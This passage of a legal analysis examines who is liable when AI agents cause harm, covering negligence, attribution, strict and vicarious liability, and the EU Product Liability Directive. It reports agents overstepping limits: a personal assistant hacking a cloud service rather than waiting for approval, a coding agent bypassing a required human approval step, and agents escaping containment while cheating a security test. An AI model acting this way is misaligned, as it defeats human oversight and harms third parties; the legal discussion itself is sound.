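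A supplier can sometimes avoid such a law by choosing another country's law to govern the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms apply Irish law to UK customers, so a British company might be unable to rely on the 1977 Act against Anthropic. Other rules are harder to avoid. Under the PLD, for example, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the people the directive protects.

Disclaimers in the supply chain don't bind the owner of the garden wall, but they could still affect her claim. IMDA's group thought a supplier's disclaimer might influence whether a court finds that the supplier owed a duty of care in negligence, or how far that duty extends.

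## Negligence and responsibility for what an agent does

To win a negligence claim, the owner of the garden wall must prove four things against each party she sues: that the party owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was not too remote. A loss is not too remote if the party could reasonably have foreseen damage of that type.

### Whose losses count

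A duty of care is easiest to establish when an agent damages property or injures someone. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, and it covers any activity with a foreseeable risk of injury to others. The broken wall and the flooded printing works are property damage. The landscaping firm and the system provider would struggle to deny that they owed any care to people near a delivery or a pump. The model developer and the address service could argue that they were too far removed from the accident.

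Singapore's courts call this closeness "proximity", and they also consider whether any policy reason counts against a duty. IMDA's working group found proximity difficult in the case of Alice, whose personal assistant hacks into a cloud service to book her a class. The cloud company loses money while its service is down. The agent also accidentally publishes other customers' documents, which identity thieves then use. The group agreed that such harm was foreseeable, but if the assistant's provider owed a duty of care to all these strangers, that would come close to a duty to the whole world. One possible answer is that providers intend their products for use at scale, and people already expect them to fix security holes.

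The losses in Alice's case are also purely financial, which is a separate obstacle. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a client, a lender relied on the audit and lost money, and New York's highest court denied the lender compensation. Without a contract or some other special relationship, US law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts giving market tips. The trader owes nothing to anyone who follows them, and under the orthodox rule a careless developer likewise owes nothing to a stranger whom its agent defrauds. This rule matters a great deal for agents because much of what they can do to people (overcharging them, cancelling their bookings, locking them out of accounts) causes financial loss without physical damage.

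### What each party should have done

IMDA's group worked out what reasonable care might require of each party by looking at what that party controlled. The middle column of the table follows the group's analysis of Alice's assistant, and the right column applies the same method to the gravel order.

| Party | Alice's assistant | The gravel order |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose the limits of its guardrails | Train the model to ask when two answers fit |
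| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | Mark addresses that are nearly identical |
| System provider | Test the agent for disobedience and illegal acts; build in human approval; disclose remaining risks | Add a step to confirm ambiguous addresses |
| Deployer | None: Alice uses the agent privately | Limit the orders that the agent can place without approval |
| End user | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive tasks; monitor it within reason | Type the postcode |

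The tool provider has the best defence in Alice's case because its software, which let the agent click and type in a browser, worked correctly. The claimant would have to argue that the provider should have prevented a working tool from carrying out a bad decision.

The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive, and it's hard to see what else she should have done. She could have watched it constantly, but then she would have had little reason to use it to book the class. The landscaping firm should meet a higher standard. A business chooses which tasks to give an agent, and the group thought that choosing an unsuitable task could itself be careless. Oversight could also vary with the risk, with a person approving important decisions and checking only the exceptions among routine ones.

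The group could not say how much detail a court should require a developer to specify for an agent designed to work things out for itself. In the gravel case, the model chose the wrong one of two plausible addresses, a mistake that a careful clerk might make. The wall's owner therefore has a much better argument against the system provider, for omitting the confirmation step, than against the model's developer.

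A breach must also have caused the loss. In a record of its reasoning, Alice's assistant wrote that it should consult her, noted that she was asleep, and decided to go ahead because the class might fill up. If the record is accurate, a better-worded instruction would have made no difference, so any carelessness in Alice's wording did not cause the hack. But such records do not always accurately reflect how a model reached its decision.

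### Foreseeable harm from unforeseeable acts

A claimant in negligence has to show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not the manner in which it happened. This usually weakens a company's defence that nobody could have foreseen its agent's bizarre behaviour.

The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that, although the explosion was unforeseeable, the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability.

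IMDA's paper applies the rule to a company that uses a trading agent. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other people's accounts, but it would foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, if only by trading badly. The pump agent is a simpler case because its owner can foresee water damage. It does not matter if the agent opened the valve because it misread an email about maintenance.

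Liability can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Financial loss to a third party" is foreseeable when a personal assistant can spend money, but "loss from a computer break-in" may not be. The group thought a court might see the hacking as an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from booking a class. As agents take on more kinds of task, some will cause harm of a truly unexpected type, and perhaps nobody will be liable for it.

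Some members argued that everyone in the business knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that builds or uses one has foreseen that it may do something unexpected and has accepted that risk. Members heard about a real coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step, which was meant as a safeguard, and released the fix. Members who disagreed thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless the claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

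The objectors seem right about remoteness. If "something unexpected" counted as a type of harm, every harm would be foreseeable and remoteness would no longer limit liability. But if an agent is known to be unpredictable, that is a good reason to require more care in advance. A property manager who has read about agents getting around approval steps should consider a valve that software cannot open.

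If everyone takes that care and the agent still causes harm, the loss stays with the victim.

### When an agent's act counts as somebody else's

A negligence claim concerns what people did before the accident. Attribution is the separate question of whether the law treats the agent's own act as the act of a person or company behind it. If it does, that person or company may be bound by a contract they never read, or liable for a wrong even though they were careful. Employers are already in this position under vicarious liability, which makes them liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

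IMDA's group saw little difficulty in assigning responsibility when an agent follows its instructions, because a court can "look through" the software to the person who gave them. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent departs from its instructions and no human intended what it did. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyzes such problems using the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes different rules depending on how the user and agent interact. It would apply the ordinary rules on defects and warnings if the user employs the agent purely as a tool, but would borrow the test of control that courts use for independent contractors if user and agent plan together.

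Three well-known cases bear on attribution, though none of them involved an agent in the full sense.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

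The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also the airline's customer, which created the special relationship that the wall's owner and the cloud company lack. He sued only the airline, so the tribunal did not consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should share the cost.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, concerned trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake. A contract can fail if one side is mistaken and the other knows it. Because a program can't know anything, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote it. He had not known of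 any mistake, so the trades remained valid.

One judge disagreed and would have asked whether every reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have seen them as a serious error. IMDA's paper points out that the ruling concerned only one doctrine of contract law and a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. The majority's test would fit an AI agent badly, because the agent may do things its programmer never considered, and the company behind it could use that as an excuse. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but leaves traders less certain which contracts courts will uphold.

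In *Mobley v. Workday*, the "agent" is a company. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which employers use to sort job applications, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. US anti-discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she did so because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability.

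In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, a company that takes part in regulated hiring activity for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct.

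The case is still far from a verdict. More than 15,000 people have joined a collective claim for age discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and refuse class status for the other claims, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that each customer switches on and configures the features at issue (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

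So far, Judge Lin has decided only that the applicants may try to prove their case. Her reasoning also depends on statutes that cover an employer's agents, and no such statute would help the owner of the wall. Still, her reasoning shows how a system provider can become liable for a decision its customer would once have made.

The first large group of US tort suits over general-purpose models, which Ramakrishnan lists, mostly concerns what chatbots said to their users. Those cases will test how careful a developer must be, but they will not settle when an agent's order, payment or deletion counts as the act of the company that ran the agent.

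### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has legislated against the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mills reports a narrower rule in Connecticut, where, since October 2026, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

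AB 316 leaves the other defences available. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or produce evidence that somebody else was at fault. If a pump agent in California flooded the printing works, its system provider could not argue that nobody was responsible because the agent opened the valve by itself. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a flood, which is often the same argument in a legally permitted form. It could also blame the property manager for not employing a technician, or the model developer for a faulty model.

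The law's main use is to stop defendants from jointly blaming the AI agent, which nobody can sue. It does not create a duty of care, lower the standard of proof or determine which defendant should pay. A victim who cannot show that any defendant was careless still loses.

### Two proposals for changing negligence law

Ramakrishnan wants judges to develop negligence law in two ways. The first is a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts (such as fraud and false imprisonment) if a human did them. One of his examples is a shop's security agent that locks the doors on an innocent customer. Most common-law courts protect people from deliberate but not careless imprisonment. The agent is not a person and its developer intended nothing, so at present the customer might have no claim against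 anybody.

This duty would help the cloud company in Alice's case, because breaking into a computer system is a crime. It is deliberately narrow. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress might make developers liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown fond of, and a general duty to prevent financial loss through fraud might make a teacher liable if a programming student turned to crime.

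He offers several grounds for it. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those promises may have headed off stricter regulation. Developers also made the agent and its tendencies, so they are more closely connected to it than an employer is to an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The comparison is imperfect because the bank allegedly had warning signs about one particular man, whereas a developer may know only that models sometimes deceive people in tests.

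The duty might even extend to a customer who loses money by relying on an offer that a small business's customer-service agent made by mistake. Ramakrishnan thinks that neither contract law nor agency law seems to hold the business to the offer, so he would consider a claim against the developer. *Moffatt* suggests that the customer might not need to sue the developer, since the tribunal made the airline pay because it had been careless about what its chatbot told people.

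His second proposal is a malfunction rule, which would make negligence easier to prove. In a US jury trial, a claimant normally has to produce some evidence of carelessness before the judge will let the jury decide. Under the malfunction rule, she could instead show that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, and the jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had been careful.

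Courts already draw such inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is the kind that usually results from negligence. The rule would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness. Finding one can be hard because many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

He suggests two tests for a malfunction: whether the act would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Alice's assistant malfunctioned under the first test and the pump agent under the second. The ordering agent probably didn't malfunction under either, since it only confused two similar addresses, so the wall's owner would still need evidence that somebody was careless.

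The rule also works better for a chatbot, where one company often supplies everything, than for an agent with several suppliers. The traditional form of *res ipsa loquitur* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. He prefers a newer form, which considers whether such accidents usually result from the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant. But if an agent opens the wrong valve and causes a flood, the careless party could easily be the model developer, the system provider or the company that connected the pumps. A jury allowed to infer the developer's negligence from the flood alone might blame the wrong party.

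### Negligence against strict liability

Ramakrishnan thinks that, with these changes, negligence would govern AI developers better than strict liability. Besides his points about bankruptcy and testing, his main reason is that general-purpose models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and a university that carelessly retrains a model for medical diagnosis and harms a patient. If developers had to pay for such harm regardless of fault, they would make their models less helpful. For example, a model might refuse to discuss the safe dose of a common medicine because a few people would misuse the answer.

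Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. US courts already have such a category for activities, but it excludes those in common use, and powerful models are spreading quickly. He also doubts that anyone could say which capabilities qualify. A model that attacks power stations by itself seems to belong in the category, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software does, or one that finds flaws in simple software. These models differ in how much risk they create and what good they do, which courts already weigh in negligence cases.

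Shavell and Weil make a good argument for strict liability even when an activity benefits outsiders. They argue that the government should subsidise such an activity and still make those who carry it out pay for the harm it does. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats one risky question about medicine. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would, and no government could administer so many. This answer is convincing for free medical information but less so for the pump agent, because the property manager gets most of the benefit and pays for it. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack, an English judge made a similar point, that people should stop using a dangerous machine if it does not earn enough to pay for its damage.

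Several members of IMDA's group also thought strict liability would help victims, who would no longer have to trace a fault through training, design and use. Others objected that it treats careful and careless companies alike. That is only partly true, since careful companies should have fewer accidents to pay for. The members who favoured strict liability added that even a careful company has chosen to release something it knows is unpredictable.

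Opponents of strict liability had a stronger argument about scale. A defective kettle can injure the people near it, but an agent's mistakes may spread in ways nobody can estimate in advance, and companies may avoid a market with unlimited risk. The group considered compromises such as restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping damages, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the defendant.

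### Treating an agent like an employee

Vicarious liability would make the user or developer pay whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would fill many gaps in negligence law and would work for acts like fraud. His objections are about its limits and the idea that a machine can be negligent.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts covers only acts done as part of the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the fraud is arguably outside its job. A developer that releases a model for download no longer controls it, so the model can hardly be working for the developer. The rule also would not cover a testing firm that carelessly missed an agent's dangerous tendency, because the agent never worked for that firm.

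It can also be hard to say whether an agent was negligent. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it invented the answer, it was arguably careless. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer had supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, yet the developer is at least as much to blame. Some scholars would compare an agent's error rate with that of human professionals. But no human profession runs smart homes, so this comparison is unavailable when an agent running one burns it down. The comparison also becomes less useful once most doctors use the same diagnostic model, because the professional standard then includes the model's own errors.

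These objections are mostly about developers. The argument for vicarious liability is stronger when a business gives an agent work that an employee would otherwise do. If the landscaping firm's clerk had carelessly sent the gravel to the wrong address, the firm would have had to pay for the wall. It seems odd that the firm could escape liability by replacing the clerk with software.

The same rule would be harsh on Alice. In US law, an employee's act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer. But Alice's assistant broke into the cloud service to do what she had asked. If courts treated her as its employer, she might owe the cloud company its losses, even though she had told the assistant to ask first and had less control over it than anyone who built it.

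### Sorting agents like animals

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center first ask whether an agent has an owner. They draw on medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they classify AI systems by the danger they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

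| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower danger | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher danger | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull has to compensate anyone it harms, and a pit bull also needs closer regulation, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock therefore wants rules that encourage agents to have owners. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and that a shop could let unknown agents browse but not buy.

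He also raises the possibility of giving some agents a form of legal personhood, so that victims could sue them directly. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other artificial persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. If an agent had legal personhood but no such human behind it, victims could sue it, but the court would have no one to question or replace.

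Collars are a useful idea because they address cases with no known defendant, which negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability all handle badly. But the comparison with dogs is less helpful when there are several possible defendants. A dog usually has one keeper, while the gravel agent has a subscriber, a builder and a model developer, and the framework does not determine which of them is its owner.

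Farrar's real example of a wolf is also debatable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet while trying to cheat on a security test, and broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. The agents were dangerous and out of control, but everybody knew they were OpenAI's. Hugging Face could try to show that OpenAI had been careless in containing them, and would not have to prove that OpenAI had sold or released anything.

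## Product liability: claims against makers without proof of fault

If everyone behind an agent has taken reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Product liability can still make a manufacturer pay if its product was unsafe. The EU introduced such a rule in 1985 for goods like kettles and cars. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), extends the rule to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

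Suppose the flood that followed the pump agent's faulty update reaches a basement flat as well as the printing works, and does €20,000 worth of damage to the flat's floors and furniture. The owner, who lives there, has no contract with the companies behind the agent and does not know which of them made a mistake.

### Software as a product

Article 4(1) lists software among the products the directive covers. Lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 rules covered it. According to recital 13, in the directive's introduction, software is a product whether the customer installs it or reaches it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer. The pump agent is therefore a product even though it runs on its provider's servers.

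Information is not a product, so in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health column mistakenly said hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's bad advice resembles that column, although a claimant could argue that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The flat owner avoids this difficulty because the agent opened the valve itself. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage through its execution, which describes an agent better than a chatbot.

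The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). A volunteer who publishes a free connector between agents and pumps is therefore not liable to the flat owner under the directive. But if the system provider builds that connector into its agent, the provider is liable for the connector's defects (recital 15).

Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or its ability to work with other programs. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own apps, suspects that the business connection matters more than the fact that the model is free. Article 4(7) supports this view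 because it covers free supply that is part of a commercial activity.

### Which losses count

Article 5 allows claims only by human beings and by those who have taken over their claims, such as insurers that have already paid them. Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that these claims can cover.

| Loss | Can a private person claim for it under the PLD? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes: Article 6(1)(a) |
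| Furniture in a home | Yes: Article 6(1)(b) |
| A laptop used for both work and private life | Yes: only property used exclusively for professional purposes is outside |
| A sole trader's printing press | No: exclusively professional property |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, if getting them back costs money: Article 6(1)(c) and recital 20 |
| A deleted contact list used for both clients and friends | No: any professional use puts data outside (recital 22) |
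| Money lost to a fraudster, a cancelled booking, a bad trade | No: pure economic loss (recital 24) |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | No, not by itself (recital 24) |
| The defective agent, or a device sold with the agent built in | No: Article 6(1)(b)(i) and (ii) |

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property or data. If there is such injury or damage, Article 6(2) covers all resulting material losses, so the flat owner can also claim the cost of a hotel while her floors dry. She can claim for pain and suffering, or other non-material harm, only as far as national law allows.

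Like the rule on purely financial loss in negligence, these limits exclude much of the harm that agents do. An agent can pay a forged invoice, cancel a family's flights and delete a company's customer database without giving anyone a claim under the PLD. In Alice's case, the cloud company cannot claim because it is a company, and the customers whose documents leaked cannot claim because their data was exposed but not destroyed.

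The printing works cannot recover any of its €1,000,000 loss under the PLD either. The flood did €1,020,000 of damage in all, and the PLD covers about 2% of it. Article 6(3) does not affect other kinds of liability, so the printing works can still sue for negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in early 2025, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

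The PLD helps people with small losses by dropping the 1985 rules' exclusion of the first €500 of property damage. The owner of the garden wall could claim the full €3,000 if she could show that the ordering agent was defective.

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to Recital 30, the test concerns safety, not fitness for use, and the court must consider what the public at large may expect, not what the victim expected.

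The wall's owner could lose on the last point. The ordering agent's provider would argue that an agent which picks the wrong street performs poorly but is not dangerous, and that the danger came from the way the driver tipped the load. She could reply that sending two tonnes of gravel to a place where nobody expects it creates a foreseeable hazard. The provider's argument looks stronger, so she may do better in negligence, where she can point to the missing confirmation step. An agent that controls valves is different, because people mainly expect it not to flood the building.

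Article 7(2) lists circumstances for the court to consider, several of which closely fit agents: reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to go on learning, the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, and cybersecurity requirements. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A provider therefore gains little by pleading that its agent acted unpredictably, an argument that IMDA's group found very hard to deal with in negligence.

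Warnings give the provider little protection. Recital 31 rules out escaping liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a statement that "agents may behave unexpectedly" would not make an unsafe agent safe. Foreseeable use also includes lapses of concentration. If the pump agent sends a technician forty routine requests a day, its provider should expect him to sometimes approve one without reading it.

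The law sets no error rate above which an agent is defective. If the pump agent floods fewer buildings than human caretakers do, its provider could argue that it is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The flat owner could answer that people accept occasional mistakes from a tired caretaker but not software that opens a valve for no reason in an empty building. Courts will have to decide what to compare the agent with. Article 7(3) settles only that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because the manufacturer later improved it.

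### Who is liable

Article 8 makes several kinds of company liable, and the companies behind an agent fit into them as follows.

| Party | Position under the PLD |
|---|---|
| System provider | Manufacturer: liable for the whole agent, including defective components that it built in or approved |
| Model developer | Component manufacturer: liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective |
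| Tool provider | Liable as a component manufacturer if its tool was built into the agent, or connected to it, with the system provider's approval; otherwise only if the tool is itself a product |
| Reseller or other distributor | Liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or its own supplier |
| Deployer | Outside, unless it built, rebranded or substantially modified the agent |
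| End user | Outside |

The flat owner's simplest claim is against the system provider, because she does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the provider's own code or in the model.

A claim against the model developer is harder. A model that occasionally confuses two numbers may be safe in a chatbot but dangerous in a pump controller, so the developer can deny that the model was defective. The developer can also rely on Article 11(1)(f), which excuses a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. It would argue that the system provider let a general-purpose model open valves without any check.

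If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, against a fulfilment service provider (a company that stores, packs and dispatches goods). These rules suit physical goods better than cloud software. An American company that sells subscriptions directly to European customers may have no importer, and its agent doesn't need to be stored or packed. The AI Act requires non-European developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who may count as an authorised representative for these claims. Without one, the flat owner would have to claim against the American company itself.

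The property manager chose the agent, connected it to the pumps and decided not to pay for a technician. But the manager is not one of the "economic operators" in Article 4(15), so the flat owner has no claim against it under the PLD, however careless it was. To recover from the manager, she would have to prove negligence.

A deployer can become a manufacturer by putting its own name on the agent or by building one for itself. Article 4(10)(c) covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, so Januschewsky can count as a manufacturer even though, as he points out, the desktop tools he makes for himself never reach the market. The directive also applies to a product that a business puts into service without selling it. A property manager that used a coding agent to write its own pump controller would be liable to the flat owner as the controller's manufacturer.

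Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer under Article 8(2). If product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. For a high-risk agent, this is probably the AI Act's definition. Otherwise, Article 4(18) requires a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, alter the existing one or increase the risk.

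Suppose the manager connects the pump agent to the building's fire sprinklers, a use the provider had never considered. This gives the agent a new purpose and creates a new hazard, so the manager probably becomes a manufacturer. The manager can still escape liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect was unrelated to the part it changed. If the provider had approved the connection, the modification would have been within its control, and it would remain liable.

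### When a tool provider is liable

The PLD does not apply to services as such, and many tools that an agent calls are services. It makes an exception for a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17's examples include traffic data supplied to a navigation system. A related service is a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplied it, built it in or consented to it.

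Suppose the pump agent relies on a river-level service that the system provider built in, and a false reading makes it open a valve. The service resembles the traffic data, so the flat owner can claim against both the system provider and the company that runs the service.

Now suppose the manager added the same service through a Model Context Protocol server. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The system provider is therefore not liable for the service's defects, although its own agent might be defective if it acts on any reading without checking that it is plausible. The river-level company would be liable only if its tool were a product in its own right (recital 36). Software that customers use through the cloud qualifies, but a stream of readings looks more like information.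 Whether the flat owner has a claim against the river-level company for the same false reading could therefore depend on who connected the service.

The catalogue of outside tools that comes with many agents falls between these two cases. In Recital 50's example, the manufacturer of a smart television advertised as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company. A system provider that advertises river monitoring as a feature of its agent is in much the same position, while one that says only that the agent "works with" outside services is probably not.

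The hardest case is an agent that finds a service by itself while running. The system provider never chose the service, so it probably did not consent to it, but it wrote the software that chose it. The flat owner's best argument would be that the agent was defective because it trusted an unreliable source. The owner could bring that claim against the system provider but not against the company behind the source.

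### What the victim must prove

Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The flat owner can document the damage by photographing her floors, but the evidence of why the valve opened is on other people's servers.

She can ask the court to order disclosure under Article 9. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps the manager's admission that software controlled the valve and a plumber's report that the pipes were sound. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form she can understand. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the defendant must create by compiling what it holds, which is important when the evidence is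 a million lines of logs. The defendant can ask for her evidence in the same way.

Article 9 applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law, so if she sues only the system provider, she cannot use the directive to obtain records from the model developer or the river-level service.

The court must presume that the agent was defective if the provider fails to disclose what it should, or if the flat owner shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Breach of a mandatory safety rule can also create this presumption. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent opening a valve for no reason in an empty building may well be another, but an agent choosing between two similar addresses almost certainly is not. Once the flat owner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused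 the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

Article 10(4) is meant for cases that remain too technical even after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving what is to be presumed, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

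How much this helps depends on the country. In some countries, a claimant must normally prove her case to a high degree of probability, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes a real difference. It may add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a group representing business interests has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

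The flat owner still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and floods in other buildings after the same update would be persuasive. Recital 30 would even let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat each version of an agent as a series, the first successful claim could make later ones much easier to prove. But providers would object that an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, data and tools as well as its version.

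The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, the system provider might produce logs showing that the agent sent the right command but a rusted valve failed to respond.

### Updates, unknown defects and other defences

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). The pump agent worked properly then, and a later update introduced the fault. But Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), the manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud agent is usually as long as the agent runs.

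A manufacturer also remains liable for what its software learns after release, because recital 50 counts machine-learning algorithms as part of that software. If the pump agent learns from the manager's habits that it can skip a pressure check, the provider cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent learned this in the manager's building.

The provider can also be liable for failing to send an update. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but Article 11(2)(c) removes the defence if the product became unsafe because it lacked one. A provider that leaves a known security hole open is therefore liable if a hacker uses it to flood the flat. The provider is not liable on this ground if it supplied the fix and the product's owner failed to install it.

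Another defence, the "development-risk defence" in Article 11(1)(e), excuses a manufacturer that proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. A company that avoided testing its agent therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability rewards developers for not looking for defects. The defence may still succeed if the whole field has failed to look.

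As with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how the court describes the defect. Everyone in the business knows that models sometimes choose the wrong action, so a provider would have to show that nobody could have found the particular fault. Ordinary testing would probably have revealed that an update confuses two valves. The relevant knowledge may also include what researchers learn while the provider still controls the product. If they publish a weakness in the agent's second year, the provider could lose the defence for a flood in the third.

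Article 18 allows member states to restrict this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

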